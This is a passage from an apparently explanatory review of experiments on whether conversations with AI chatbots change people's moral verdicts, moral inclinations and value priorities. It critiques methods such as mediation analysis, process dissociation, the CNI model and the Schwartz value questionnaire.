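This makes new information a plausible cause of many changes in political opinion. But the researchers counted the claims the AI made, not the claims people came to believe. Someone who reads 25 statistics about crime may revise their estimate of the crime rate or start to think that safety matters more.

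Whether an AI changes a moral judgment by changing factual beliefs may also depend on the kind of question. A trolley problem states how many people will die, so the advice that Krügel and colleagues showed their participants could do little to change beliefs about that. People may still doubt that a stranger's body would stop a trolley. Opinions about quarantine or immigration depend on many facts that most people don't know, so there are many more factual beliefs an AI could change.

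### Why mediation analysis can't settle the route

Researchers often use a statistical method called mediation analysis to study how an AI changed people's verdicts, and a policy experiment described later relies on it. They randomly assign people to talk to the AI or not, then measure a belief and the verdict. They multiply how much the AI changed the belief by how much verdicts differ between people in the same group whose beliefs differ by one unit. The product is supposed to be the part of the AI's effect on the verdict that came from changing the belief.

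Only the first number can be read as a causal effect, because the researchers randomly assigned who talked to the AI but not what people believed. People with different beliefs may differ in other ways that affect their verdicts, or they may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their verdicts.

Suppose 100 people talk to an AI that argues against the quarantine rule. Half of them ignore its argument. The other half react like Bilal. Their weight on lives drops to 4/3, so their support falls from 2 to 0, but they still expect the rule to save three lives. When the researcher asks how many lives it would save, however, they say two, because that makes their new verdict easier to defend. In the comparison group, everyone's support is still 2 and everyone says three lives.

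On average, the AI lowered support for the rule by 1 point and the stated number of lives by 0.5. Among the people who talked to it, those who say two lives rate their support 2 points lower than those who say three. Multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives 1, so the factual belief seems to explain the whole effect, even though it played no part in it.

Asking about the belief before the verdict would not solve the problem. People who trust the AI may accept both its facts and its priorities. Their beliefs and verdicts would then change together even if only the priorities affected the verdict.

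The link between information density and persuasion has a similar limit. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, but an instruction to use facts may change a conversation's length, tone and subject as well as the number of claims.

A more reliable approach is to remove the suspected cause for randomly chosen participants. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this with conspiracy beliefs in two experiments with 2,193 people. In different groups, they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

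That instruction barred the AI from using reasoning and counterarguments as well as evidence, though it still said the theory was false. The result shows that the substance of the AI's case mattered, but not how much of the effect came from the facts alone. And because the experiment measured a factual belief, it can't show how a moral verdict would have changed.

### Comparing people with a program whose values are fixed

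Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, came closer to separating beliefs from values. In their game, a persuader, who is a person or OpenAI's o3, tries to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The player being persuaded starts without some of the facts.

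In the first experiment, the other player was a program with fixed values, so only new information could change its choice. In the third, it was a person, whose values Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. There, o3 won people over in 66% of games. The researchers calculated that the program would have sided with o3 in only 12% of games if it had the person's values and had learned the same facts. They take the gap of 54 percentage points as a sign that persuaders probably changed how people weighed the three outcomes.

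The comparison is a good idea, but their second experiment casts doubt on this conclusion. The researchers assigned people roles with specific values and offered a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. The gap was almost as large, at 49 points, even though people were not supposed to use their own values.

Other differences between people and the program can explain much of the gap. When two proposals were equally good, the program always kept its first choice, while people may have been happy to go along with the persuader. The program's calculation also used the survey answers only as "likes", "dislikes" or "is indifferent to", so someone who had always cared far more about safety than about speed could choose differently from the program without any change in values. To show a change in values, the researchers would have had to measure them again after the game.

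### Fixing, measuring and correcting the facts

The most direct test, which separated Anna from Bilal, is to give people new cases after the chat and state the facts. It depends on people accepting those facts, which Haidt's participants did not always do. Moore and colleagues had to exclude 182 of 413 games from their role-playing experiment because the player's first choice, before any persuasion, did not fit the values and facts on the screen.

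A researcher should therefore use simple cases and ask people afterwards how many lives they think the rule would save. Excluding everyone who gives the wrong number would create the same problem as in the ChatGPT trolley experiment, since the conversation may have affected who gets it wrong. It is safer to report the results for everyone first.

Researchers should also measure the relevant beliefs, along with the verdict, before and after the chat. If they have estimated a person's weights from earlier cases, they can calculate the verdict that the new belief implies. For Anna, a drop from three lives to two implies support of 0, which is what she reports. If her support had fallen to −2, the new belief could explain only half of the change.

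It is hard to know which beliefs to ask about, because an AI that makes 25 claims in one conversation may change several beliefs that the researcher never thought of. Reading the transcripts and asking people what they learned would help find them. Researchers still need cases that state the facts, because no questionnaire will cover every belief.

A changed belief also doesn't show that someone assessed the evidence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade participants of the consensus among economists on questions the participants had got wrong. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Anna, too, may have believed what the AI said about the refurbished laptops only because she trusted it. If so, she deferred to the AI about a fact, and her values didn't change.

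The third test is to correct a false claim and ask for the verdict again. If the AI says that a fictional quarantine rule would save two lives, and the researcher later explains that the true figure is three, Anna's support should return to 2. Bilal's should stay at 0, because he never believed the false figure. The researcher should also ask about the belief again, since someone who doesn't trust the correction will keep the new verdict whether or not a changed factual belief produced it.

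People may also go back to their old verdict because they think the researcher wants them to. To check this, the researcher can randomly choose some participants, correct an unimportant claim for them, such as the year the city drafted the rule, and correct the important claim only after the last rating. If their support also returns to 2, the correct number of lives was not the reason.

### When the choice of facts directs attention

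One might object that facts and values can't be separated like this, because an AI that chooses which facts to mention is already directing people's attention. Waldron quotes Rand as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The game designed by Moore and colleagues depends on such omissions. A player with fixed values would switch to the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but would choose a different proposal after learning all the facts.

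When an AI chooses which facts to mention, it can change both what people believe and how much weight they give each consideration. To separate the two effects, a researcher can give everyone the same complete list of facts after the chat, with equal space for each side, and compare their verdicts with those of people who saw the list but never talked to the AI. If the AI changed verdicts only by leaving facts out, the two groups' verdicts should match once both have read the list. If its emphasis made one consideration seem more important, that consideration should still count for more among the people who talked to it.

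The objection is harder to answer when a description is also a judgment. Saying that a rule "imprisons healthy travellers" both describes and condemns it. The model's last term has the same problem, because nobody can look up whether the harm to rights is 4. A researcher can state that 400 people will spend a week in hotel rooms, but how bad that is depends on one's values.

Suppose the AI points out that some of these travellers will miss a parent's funeral, and Bilal's support drops. He may have learned something about quarantine, or he may have come to care more about freedom. To find out which, the researcher can include the funerals in the description that everyone reads. If people who never talked to the AI then object just as strongly, the new fact is enough to explain Bilal's reaction. If he objects more strongly than they do, the conversation probably also changed how much the funerals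 matter to him. With a word like "imprisons", there may be no neutral description that both groups would accept, in which case the researcher can report that the verdict changed but not why.

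## Testing for a change in moral principles across many dilemmas

An AI might persuade Bilal that one quarantine rule goes too far, yet leave him as willing as before to restrict a few people for the sake of many. To show that it changed his moral principles, researchers would need to find a pattern in his verdicts on many cases. They usually test for principles from two rival schools of moral philosophy. Deontologists think some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they lead to a better result. Utilitarians think the right act is whichever has the best overall outcome.

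A trolley problem sets these principles against each other, so a single answer is ambiguous. Someone who would push the stranger off the bridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may not mind killing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that people with stronger psychopathic traits approve of such sacrifices more often, though they are unlikely to care more about other people's welfare. If an AI makes people more willing to push the stranger, it may have strengthened their concern for the five or weakened their objection to killing.

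### Two scores from twenty dilemmas

To tell these apart, Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used process dissociation, a method from memory research. It scores each person separately on two *moral inclinations*: the tendency to reject harmful acts as such, and the tendency to favour the best overall outcome. Participants read ten dilemmas, each in two versions, and say whether a harmful act would be appropriate.

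*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) reprints a dilemma that has two versions. In the first, you are driving along a busy street when a young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car. You can't brake in time, and if you swerve, you will kill or badly injure an old lady. Someone who rejects causing harm, whatever the outcome, would say no to swerving, while someone who wants the best outcome would say yes. Researchers call this version incongruent because the two inclinations conflict. In the congruent version, swerving would hit a group of children instead of the old lady. This would do more harm than good, so both inclinations favour saying no.

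The method assumes that outcomes settle a person's answer with probability U. When they do, the person rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. When they don't, the person rejects the harm with probability D, whichever version it is, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

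Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Clara, who followed the AI's recommendation about the laptop, rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and six of the ten incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, and her D is 0.6 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.86. These values mean that outcomes determine her answer 30% of the time, and when they don't, she rejects the harm 86% of the time.

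D is undefined for someone who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one, because U is 1 and D is 0 divided by 0. Outcomes determined all of that person's answers, so there is no evidence of how they would have answered otherwise. Near this point, D can depend on a single answer. Someone who rejects all ten congruent harms and one of ten incongruent harms has a U of 0.9 and a D of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, the highest possible score for rejecting harm.

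In most cases the two scores do seem to measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered only U, while encouraging empathy raised only D. Their method can also reveal links that don't show up in a simple count of approvals. Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* reports that both scores predicted how much being a moral person mattered to someone's identity. This was hidden in the simple count because a higher U makes people approve of more sacrifices, while a higher D makes them approve of fewer.

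### A rule-based and an outcome-based AI

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used process dissociation to test whether an AI can change people's moral inclinations. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles. Their first experiment began with 160 people, and the analysis included 124. Nearly all the others had missed a session.

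All 124 participants first judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned 60 of them to the rule-based AI and 64 to the outcome-based AI. Participants discussed each dilemma with their AI and then judged it again. The discussions averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, participants judged all 20 dilemmas alone again.

The table shows the average scores. Lyu and colleagues put them on a scale where zero is the average across both groups and all three sessions, and one unit is about one standard deviation.

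| AI | Inclination | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | To reject harm (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | To favour the best outcome (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | To reject harm (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | To favour the best outcome (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each AI strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and did not significantly change the other. The rule-based AI's group gained 0.83 units on D, the rule-based inclination, and 0.60 units of that gain remained two weeks later. The outcome-based AI's group gained 0.84 units on U, the outcome-based inclination, and 0.68 units remained. At the follow-up, the groups differed by 0.53 standard deviations on D and 0.73 on U.

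The effect on D declined by 0.23 units and the effect on U by 0.16. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the effect on D faded while the effect on U remained stable, because only the first decline was statistically significant. But the two declines are too similar to show that one effect lasts better than the other.

Regression to the mean is the main problem with the Hong Kong study, but it can't explain why the groups' scores moved apart here, because people were randomly assigned to an AI and the groups started with almost the same scores. The experiment is good evidence that the AI's principles affected people's verdicts on these dilemmas, even two weeks later.

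How much each AI contributed is less clear, because nobody in this experiment judged the dilemmas three times without an AI. Ng and colleagues found that people follow moral norms more closely when they think about reasons before deciding. If the discussions had this effect in both groups, it accounts for some of the rise in D, and the outcome-based AI's arguments cancelled it out in the other group. A second experiment, on policies, included people who never talked to an AI, but it had no follow-up.

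### What copying a few verdicts does to the scores

Lyu and colleagues scored people on the same dilemmas they had just discussed, so someone could change their score by copying the AI's verdicts without adopting a new principle.

Suppose Clara talks to the outcome-based AI and copies its verdict on three incongruent dilemmas where she would have rejected the harm. She now rejects the harm in three incongruent dilemmas instead of six, which doubles her U. If she instead talks to the rule-based AI and copies its verdict on one congruent and one incongruent dilemma, her D rises to 1 and her U stays the same.

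| Clara's answers | Congruent harms rejected | Incongruent harms rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On her own | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Copying the outcome-based AI on three dilemmas | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Copying the rule-based AI on two dilemmas | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Copying can therefore produce much the same pattern as the experiment, where each AI mainly changed one score. People sometimes follow an AI's verdict even when it gives no argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people whether or not it gave a reason.

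If Clara copied the outcome-based AI on every dilemma, her U would be 1 and researchers would exclude her from the analysis. Lyu and colleagues excluded one person who gave only utilitarian answers in the last session. One exclusion makes little difference among 124 people, but with a more persuasive AI, researchers could end up excluding many of the people it had influenced most.

The follow-up does not rule out copying either, because it used the same 20 dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap to reduce the influence of memory, and they take the lasting shift as a sign of internalisation. But a story about a mother, a baby and an old lady is easy to remember. Clara could forget everything the AI said and still recall that she had decided to swerve. If she repeated her three copied answers, her U would still be 0.60. On dilemmas the AI had never discussed, her U should fall back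 to about 0.30, whereas someone who had come to care more about outcomes should score higher on those dilemmas too.

The AI may also have changed what people believed about the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may reject a harmful act because they doubt it would work. Gawronski and Ng describe four experiments in which people paid less attention to outcomes when a dilemma described what "might" rather than "will" happen. An outcome-based AI that treats the rescue as certain could therefore raise U by removing people's doubts.

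### Rejecting harm or preferring to do nothing

In all 20 dilemmas, the harmful option requires action. A person who prefers not to intervene will therefore repeatedly reject it and get a high D, even without any particular objection to killing.

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, developed the CNI model to separate these possibilities. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). To estimate them, researchers also need dilemmas in which a norm requires people to act.

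In one set of dilemmas, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you let her out of quarantine to get treatment at home, which could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. The table shows what people would do if they cared only about outcomes, followed only norms, or always preferred inaction.

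| Possible act | Virus | Outcomes only | Norms only | Inaction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the fatal drug | Deadly | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Give her the fatal drug | Cramps | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Let her go home for treatment | Cramps | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Let her go home for treatment | Deadly | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

Process dissociation uses only dilemmas like the first two, where following the norm and preferring inaction lead to the same answer. In the CNI model, consequences settle the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms settle it with probability N, and if neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I. C then plays the same role as U, and D combines the other two:

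D = N + (1 − N) × I

Suppose someone has a C of 0.2, an N of 0.4 and an I of 0.5, which means no general preference for or against acting. Their D is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the rule-based AI raises N to 0.7, D becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If it instead raises I to 0.75 while N stays at 0.4, D becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, which is also 0.85.

Responses to the last version of the hospital dilemma can distinguish these changes. Before the conversation, this person would let the student go home 56% of the time despite the deadly virus. That figure increases to 68% if N has risen, because the norm is to save her, and falls to 44% if I has risen.

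Lyu and colleagues did not use dilemmas of this kind, so their rule-based AI may have strengthened people's commitment to moral norms or made them more reluctant to act. They cite reluctance to act to explain why people who had talked to this AI supported new policies less in the second experiment.

The two methods have already led to different interpretations. In *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, a study of Chinese students, process dissociation showed a weak link between chronic stress and D (p = 0.08), which could suggest that stressed people care more about moral rules. According to Gawronski and Ng, the CNI analysis linked stress only to a preference for inaction.

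A study of AI influence that used the CNI model would need more dilemmas, since the original set has 24 and the extended set 48. Changes in I would also be hard to measure. When researchers tested the same people a month apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

### Objections to the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, reject the idea that a preference for inaction is separate from deontology, because "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule and anyone who follows it will often refuse to act. Gawronski and Ng accept that the preference can count as deontological in this sense, but still want to measure it separately because stress and other influences can change it without changing N. The separate measure is useful for a study of AI under either view, because someone who has become reluctant to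 act may let the student die, while someone who takes the duty to save her more seriously will not.

Baron and Goodwin also argue that participants may disagree with researchers about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. One CNI dilemma asks whether to approve a ransom that would save a journalist but pay for a guerrilla group's weapons. The researchers assumed that a norm requires paying the ransom, but participants may not accept this. Gawronski and Ng report that a later analysis of the individual dilemmas supported all but this one, and they agree that researchers should drop it.

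In a reply also called *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2021), Baron and Goodwin add that traits such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas rather than how sensitive they are to norms or consequences. A conversation with an AI could have the same effect. If the AI convinces someone that a hospital director's first duty is to the public, that person may no longer think the director has a duty to send the student home. Their N would fall, even though they might be as willing as before to follow what they see as duty.

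A newer objection concerns the model's mathematical assumptions that N is the same whether a norm forbids an act or requires one, and that C is the same in all four versions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, let participants skip dilemmas they felt unable to decide, which provides enough data to test these assumptions. In their earlier work, a model with separate values for different versions fitted the answers better. Gawronski and Ng objected to that work because the option to skip may itself change how people answer. Until this is settled, researchers should look at the answers to each of the four versions as well as the three parameters. If an AI makes people refuse the fatal drug more often and also let the student go home more often, a general preference for inaction can't explain both changes.

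### Whether the dilemmas measure moral commitments

Some psychologists doubt that dilemmas about sacrificing people measure utilitarian commitments. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, argued that approval of these sacrifices often reflects antisocial tendencies and not a concern for everyone's welfare. They later proposed, in *Beyond sacrificial harm* (2018), that utilitarian thinking has two dimensions. One is a willingness to sacrifice an individual to save more people. The other is an impartial concern for everyone's well-being, which they consider the core of utilitarianism and which trolley problems leave out.

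Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied with seven studies in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. Philosophers who described themselves as utilitarians or consequentialists (who judge acts by their results) were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices. Among people without philosophical training, antisocial traits were associated with a lower D, not a higher U. Conway and colleagues therefore think that Kahane's group mistook a weaker objection to harm for a stronger utilitarian inclination.

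This is a good answer to the charge that a high U reflects callousness, but it doesn't show that people with a high U hold a utilitarian principle. Philosophers may endorse a sacrifice because of their theory, while other people do so for quite different reasons. As a post in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* argues, it doesn't follow that someone who endorses the sacrifice holds the theory. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian whenever it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. In that sense, an AI can make people's judgments more utilitarian without giving them a new principle.

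Other findings support this. Gawronski and Ng found no reliable link between C and how much people say they care impartially about everyone's well-being, which is surprising if C reflects a utilitarian commitment. They also describe two experiments in which people reported how many of 70 coin flips they had predicted correctly. People could lie to earn more money for themselves in one experiment and for a charity in the other. Those with a higher N lied less in both. Those with a higher C did not lie more for the charity, although a consistent utilitarian might have. N therefore seems more likely than C to reflect something that also guides behavior.

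D, too, depends on more than a rule against harm. In *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine a firefighter who can save five people only by trapping a sixth. In some versions, the sixth person had started the fire for fun. Across four studies of such dilemmas with 1,116 people, D was lower when the victim was guilty, while U did not change. An AI could therefore lower D by making the victims seem less innocent, without changing the person's principles.

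Conway and colleagues state in the same paper that U and D reflect only patterns of answers, not philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. Gawronski and Ng similarly say that the CNI model measures only whether judgments conform to a rule, not whether people reach them by thinking about the rule. The developers of these methods therefore claim less for the scores than Lyu and colleagues do, who conclude that AI can shape human morality.

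One way to learn more about people's principles is to ask them to defend a general view. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer did this in an argumentative task and used the answers to sort participants by their moral outlook. If someone endorses a rule, defends it against objections and applies it to unfamiliar dilemmas, that is better evidence of a principle than a high D. But after talking to an AI, a person may defend the rule with arguments they have just heard, as Dan does when he talks about integrity, so their verdicts on the unfamiliar dilemmas should count for more than their defence.

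## Measuring whether value priorities moved

Scores from moral dilemmas describe patterns in people's verdicts, so a researcher can only infer from them that Bilal cares less about loyalty. Asking people what matters to them before and after they talk to an AI is more direct, and psychologists have well-tested questionnaires for this. Even then, a lower rating for loyalty could mean that it matters less to Bilal or that he now reads the question differently.

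### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges values in a circle. Values that people can pursue in the same action lie close together, and values that conflict lie on opposite sides. The circle has no natural divisions, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they need. Schwartz first used ten and later nineteen, which he groups into four higher-order values.

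| Higher-order value | What it covers | Opposite | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought and action, novelty | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Success, wealth, power over others | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, following rules | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for friends and family, justice, tolerance, nature | Self-enhancement | Social |

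Three of the nineteen values fall on the borders between groups: pleasure, humility, and "face" (protecting one's public image). In the laptop case, the extra $100 appeals to self-enhancement, while loyalty to the uncle belongs to self-transcendence, on the opposite side of the circle.

Schwartz developed the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) to measure these values. It has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. One reads "It is important to her to have a good time". People rate how similar each portrait is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and most finish in four to eight minutes. They only have to recognise themselves in a description, so they don't need an abstract idea of their own values. The portraits mention no particular situation, since values are supposed to hold across situations.

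The questionnaire works reasonably well in many countries. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a Chinese version measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 people. Researchers repeating the Hong Kong chatbot study could therefore measure values as well as verdicts.

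### Why researchers subtract each person's average

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. If one person rates every portrait 5 and another rates every portrait 3, neither puts any value ahead of the others, so their priorities are the same. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores by subtracting a person's average rating across all portraits from their score on each value. A positive centred score means the value matters more to the person than their values do on average.

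Suppose Bilal answers a short form with nineteen portraits, one for each value. Four measure openness to change (including pleasure), three self-enhancement, five conservation and five self-transcendence. He rates the remaining two, on face and humility, 3 each. After talking to an AI, he rates each self-enhancement portrait one point higher and changes nothing else.

| | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Average of all 19 |
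|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Ratings after | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.16 |
| Centred before | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Centred after | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.84 | |

Bilal's centred score for self-transcendence falls from 1 to 0.84, although he rated those portraits the same as before. The three higher ratings raised his overall average, and subtracting a larger average lowers every other score. Centred scores can only show that one value rose relative to another, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from them that Bilal had come to care less about other people.

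Centring can also hide a real change. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating reflects more than a habit of ticking high or low numbers. Someone who rates every value low may not be guided much by values. If an AI made a person more cynical about everything, all their ratings would fall together and their centred scores would stay the same.

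Centring the ratings can greatly change the results. Borg and Bardi cite a review of studies on values and personality in which the correlation between valuing power and being agreeable was −0.57 with centred ratings and only −0.25 with uncentred ones. A study of AI influence should report both kinds of score.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues used this questionnaire to test whether a conversation can shift people's priorities when the AI isn't trying to persuade them. In their preregistered experiment, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, in which someone's own plans conflict with what they may owe their family or partner. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and a partner who likes the current city. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to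 protect the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old has just signed a lease on a home two hours away, but he pays half his family's rent and looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability.

Participants handled the first dilemma alone. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and another 50 to read a fixed text. They told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and help people reason, but never to recommend anything or argue for a value. Every chat opened with the same question about what was worth weighing. Participants then wrote their own messages and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The fixed text appeared in the same window. It was based on answers from the same three models and restated points already in the dilemma. Everyone handled the third dilemma without AI.

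After each piece of advice, participants filled in a different third of the questionnaire, so nobody saw the same portrait twice. This kept people from repeating remembered answers, but the method only works if the three forms are equivalent. In a separate test with 100 people, scores from each form correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. The forms' averages still differed by up to 0.37 points, about the size of the effect the researchers later found. The researchers therefore varied the order of the forms, gave every group the same mix of forms at each stage, and adjusted for the remaining differences.

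Their main measure was how far a person puts personal values ahead of social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 count the portraits for each higher-order value. A score of zero means personal and social values get equal weight. Before the chat, Bilal's score is (4 × 0 + 3 × (−1)) / 7 − (5 × 0 + 5 × 1) / 10 = −0.43 − 0.50 = −0.93. Afterwards it is −0.16 − 0.34 = −0.50, a rise of 0.43 points.

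The average is subtracted once on each side of the formula, so it cancels out, and Bilal's uncentred ratings also give −0.93 and −0.50. Centring therefore can't explain the main result, though it could explain the scores for the four separate values.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, the three chatbot groups had moved to the personal side. Compared with the reading group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. The differences between the chatbots were too small to distinguish from chance. The rise with ChatGPT is as large as Bilal's, so it matches the change that would result if everyone in the group rated each self-enhancement portrait one point higher.

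Self-enhancement accounts for most of the shift. Its centred score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the reading group. If people had changed only the three self-enhancement ratings, those ratings would have risen by 0.64 to 0.70 points before centring, and personal focus by 0.27 to 0.30. The centred score for self-transcendence fell, but the uncentred ratings fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points. Rahman and colleagues rightly conclude that success and status gained importance without a comparable loss of concern for others.

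By the third dilemma, the chatbot groups differed from the reading group by −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Personal focus had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and risen by 0.11 points in the reading group, so the reading group's rise accounted for roughly 30% of the narrowing. Anyone who gives advice on several such dilemmas may show a similar rise, in which case personal focus in the chatbot groups would also have risen a little without a chat.

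The experiment could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 points between two chatbots, and comparisons with the reading group are about equally precise.

### What the reading group leaves open

The reading group also read AI-written text, so the experiment compares talking to an AI with reading what one wrote. If the text itself shifted people's priorities, the comparison would miss that part of the effect. To estimate the whole effect of using AI, the researchers would also have needed a group that saw only the dilemma.

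The people who chatted also spent longer on the second stage than the people who read, 12 to 14 minutes against 9, and had to put their own thoughts into words. The chatbot could raise new points, while the fixed text only repeated points from the dilemma. A ten-minute conversation with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange itself from the effect of the extra time and reflection.

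Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models determine the direction of the shift. Earlier studies found that commercial chatbots tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This would explain why three companies' models had similar effects. But the researchers did not measure which values the chatbots expressed in these conversations. Discussing a stranger's career or studies for ten minutes may make people think more about ambition, whoever they talk to. A study could test this by randomly telling the chatbot to spend more time on either the person's plans or their family, without recommending anything.

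The timing of the questionnaire may also have affected the ratings. Participants filled it in immediately after writing advice that reused some of their chatbot's words and ideas, and people sometimes infer what they care about from what they have just written. The readers also wrote advice first, so writing alone can't explain the difference. But if the chat led someone to write more about career prospects, the writing may have helped to shift their ratings. Asking half the participants to fill in the questionnaire before writing would show how much the writing contributed.

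Participants probably didn't give these answers to please the researchers, who had told them the study was about giving advice and assessing AI and didn't mention changes in values until the end. How favourably people rated their chatbot also did not reliably predict how far their priorities shifted.

### A passing shift in what comes to mind

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), the review of value experiments that Rahman and colleagues cite, helps to interpret a shift that disappears within minutes. It distinguishes how easily a value comes to mind from how important it is to a person. A song can make someone think of pleasure even if pleasure isn't important to them. If asked about their values straight away, they will probably rate pleasure higher than they would have without the song. A questionnaire given only once, right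 after a chat, can't show whether a value became more important or just came to mind more easily.

The quick return in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that the chats mostly affected what came to mind. But participants read and wrote about a new dilemma in the meantime, which may have displaced the old one. Without it, the shift might have lasted for an hour or an evening.

A temporary shift in value priorities can still affect a decision. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment in which students cooperated more in a game after researchers reminded them of self-transcendence values, and competed more after reminders of self-enhancement values. People often consult an AI just before they decide, when their priorities are most likely to differ from their usual ones.

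Rahman and colleagues did not show that this happened to their participants. They did not score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the chatbot groups more often advised taking the job or moving out. Participants were also advising strangers, and people might weigh success and family differently when their own partner is involved.

Researchers have produced similar shifts without AI. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and Ng, who showed students in China ten pictures associated with either Western or Chinese culture. Personal values rose by 0.40 standard deviations after the Western pictures, and social values rose by 0.43 after the Chinese ones. The designs are too different for an exact comparison. Still, ten pictures seem to have moved people along the same axis about as far as ten minutes with a chatbot, so a shift of this size can happen without anyone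 reconsidering what they believe in.

In another experiment, Maio and colleagues showed students a made-up ranking of values, supposedly from their peers. Students read why the top value was important and wrote about why their peers might admire it. They then rated that value higher and the values on the opposite side of the circle lower. An AI could do something similar by telling users what most people care about.

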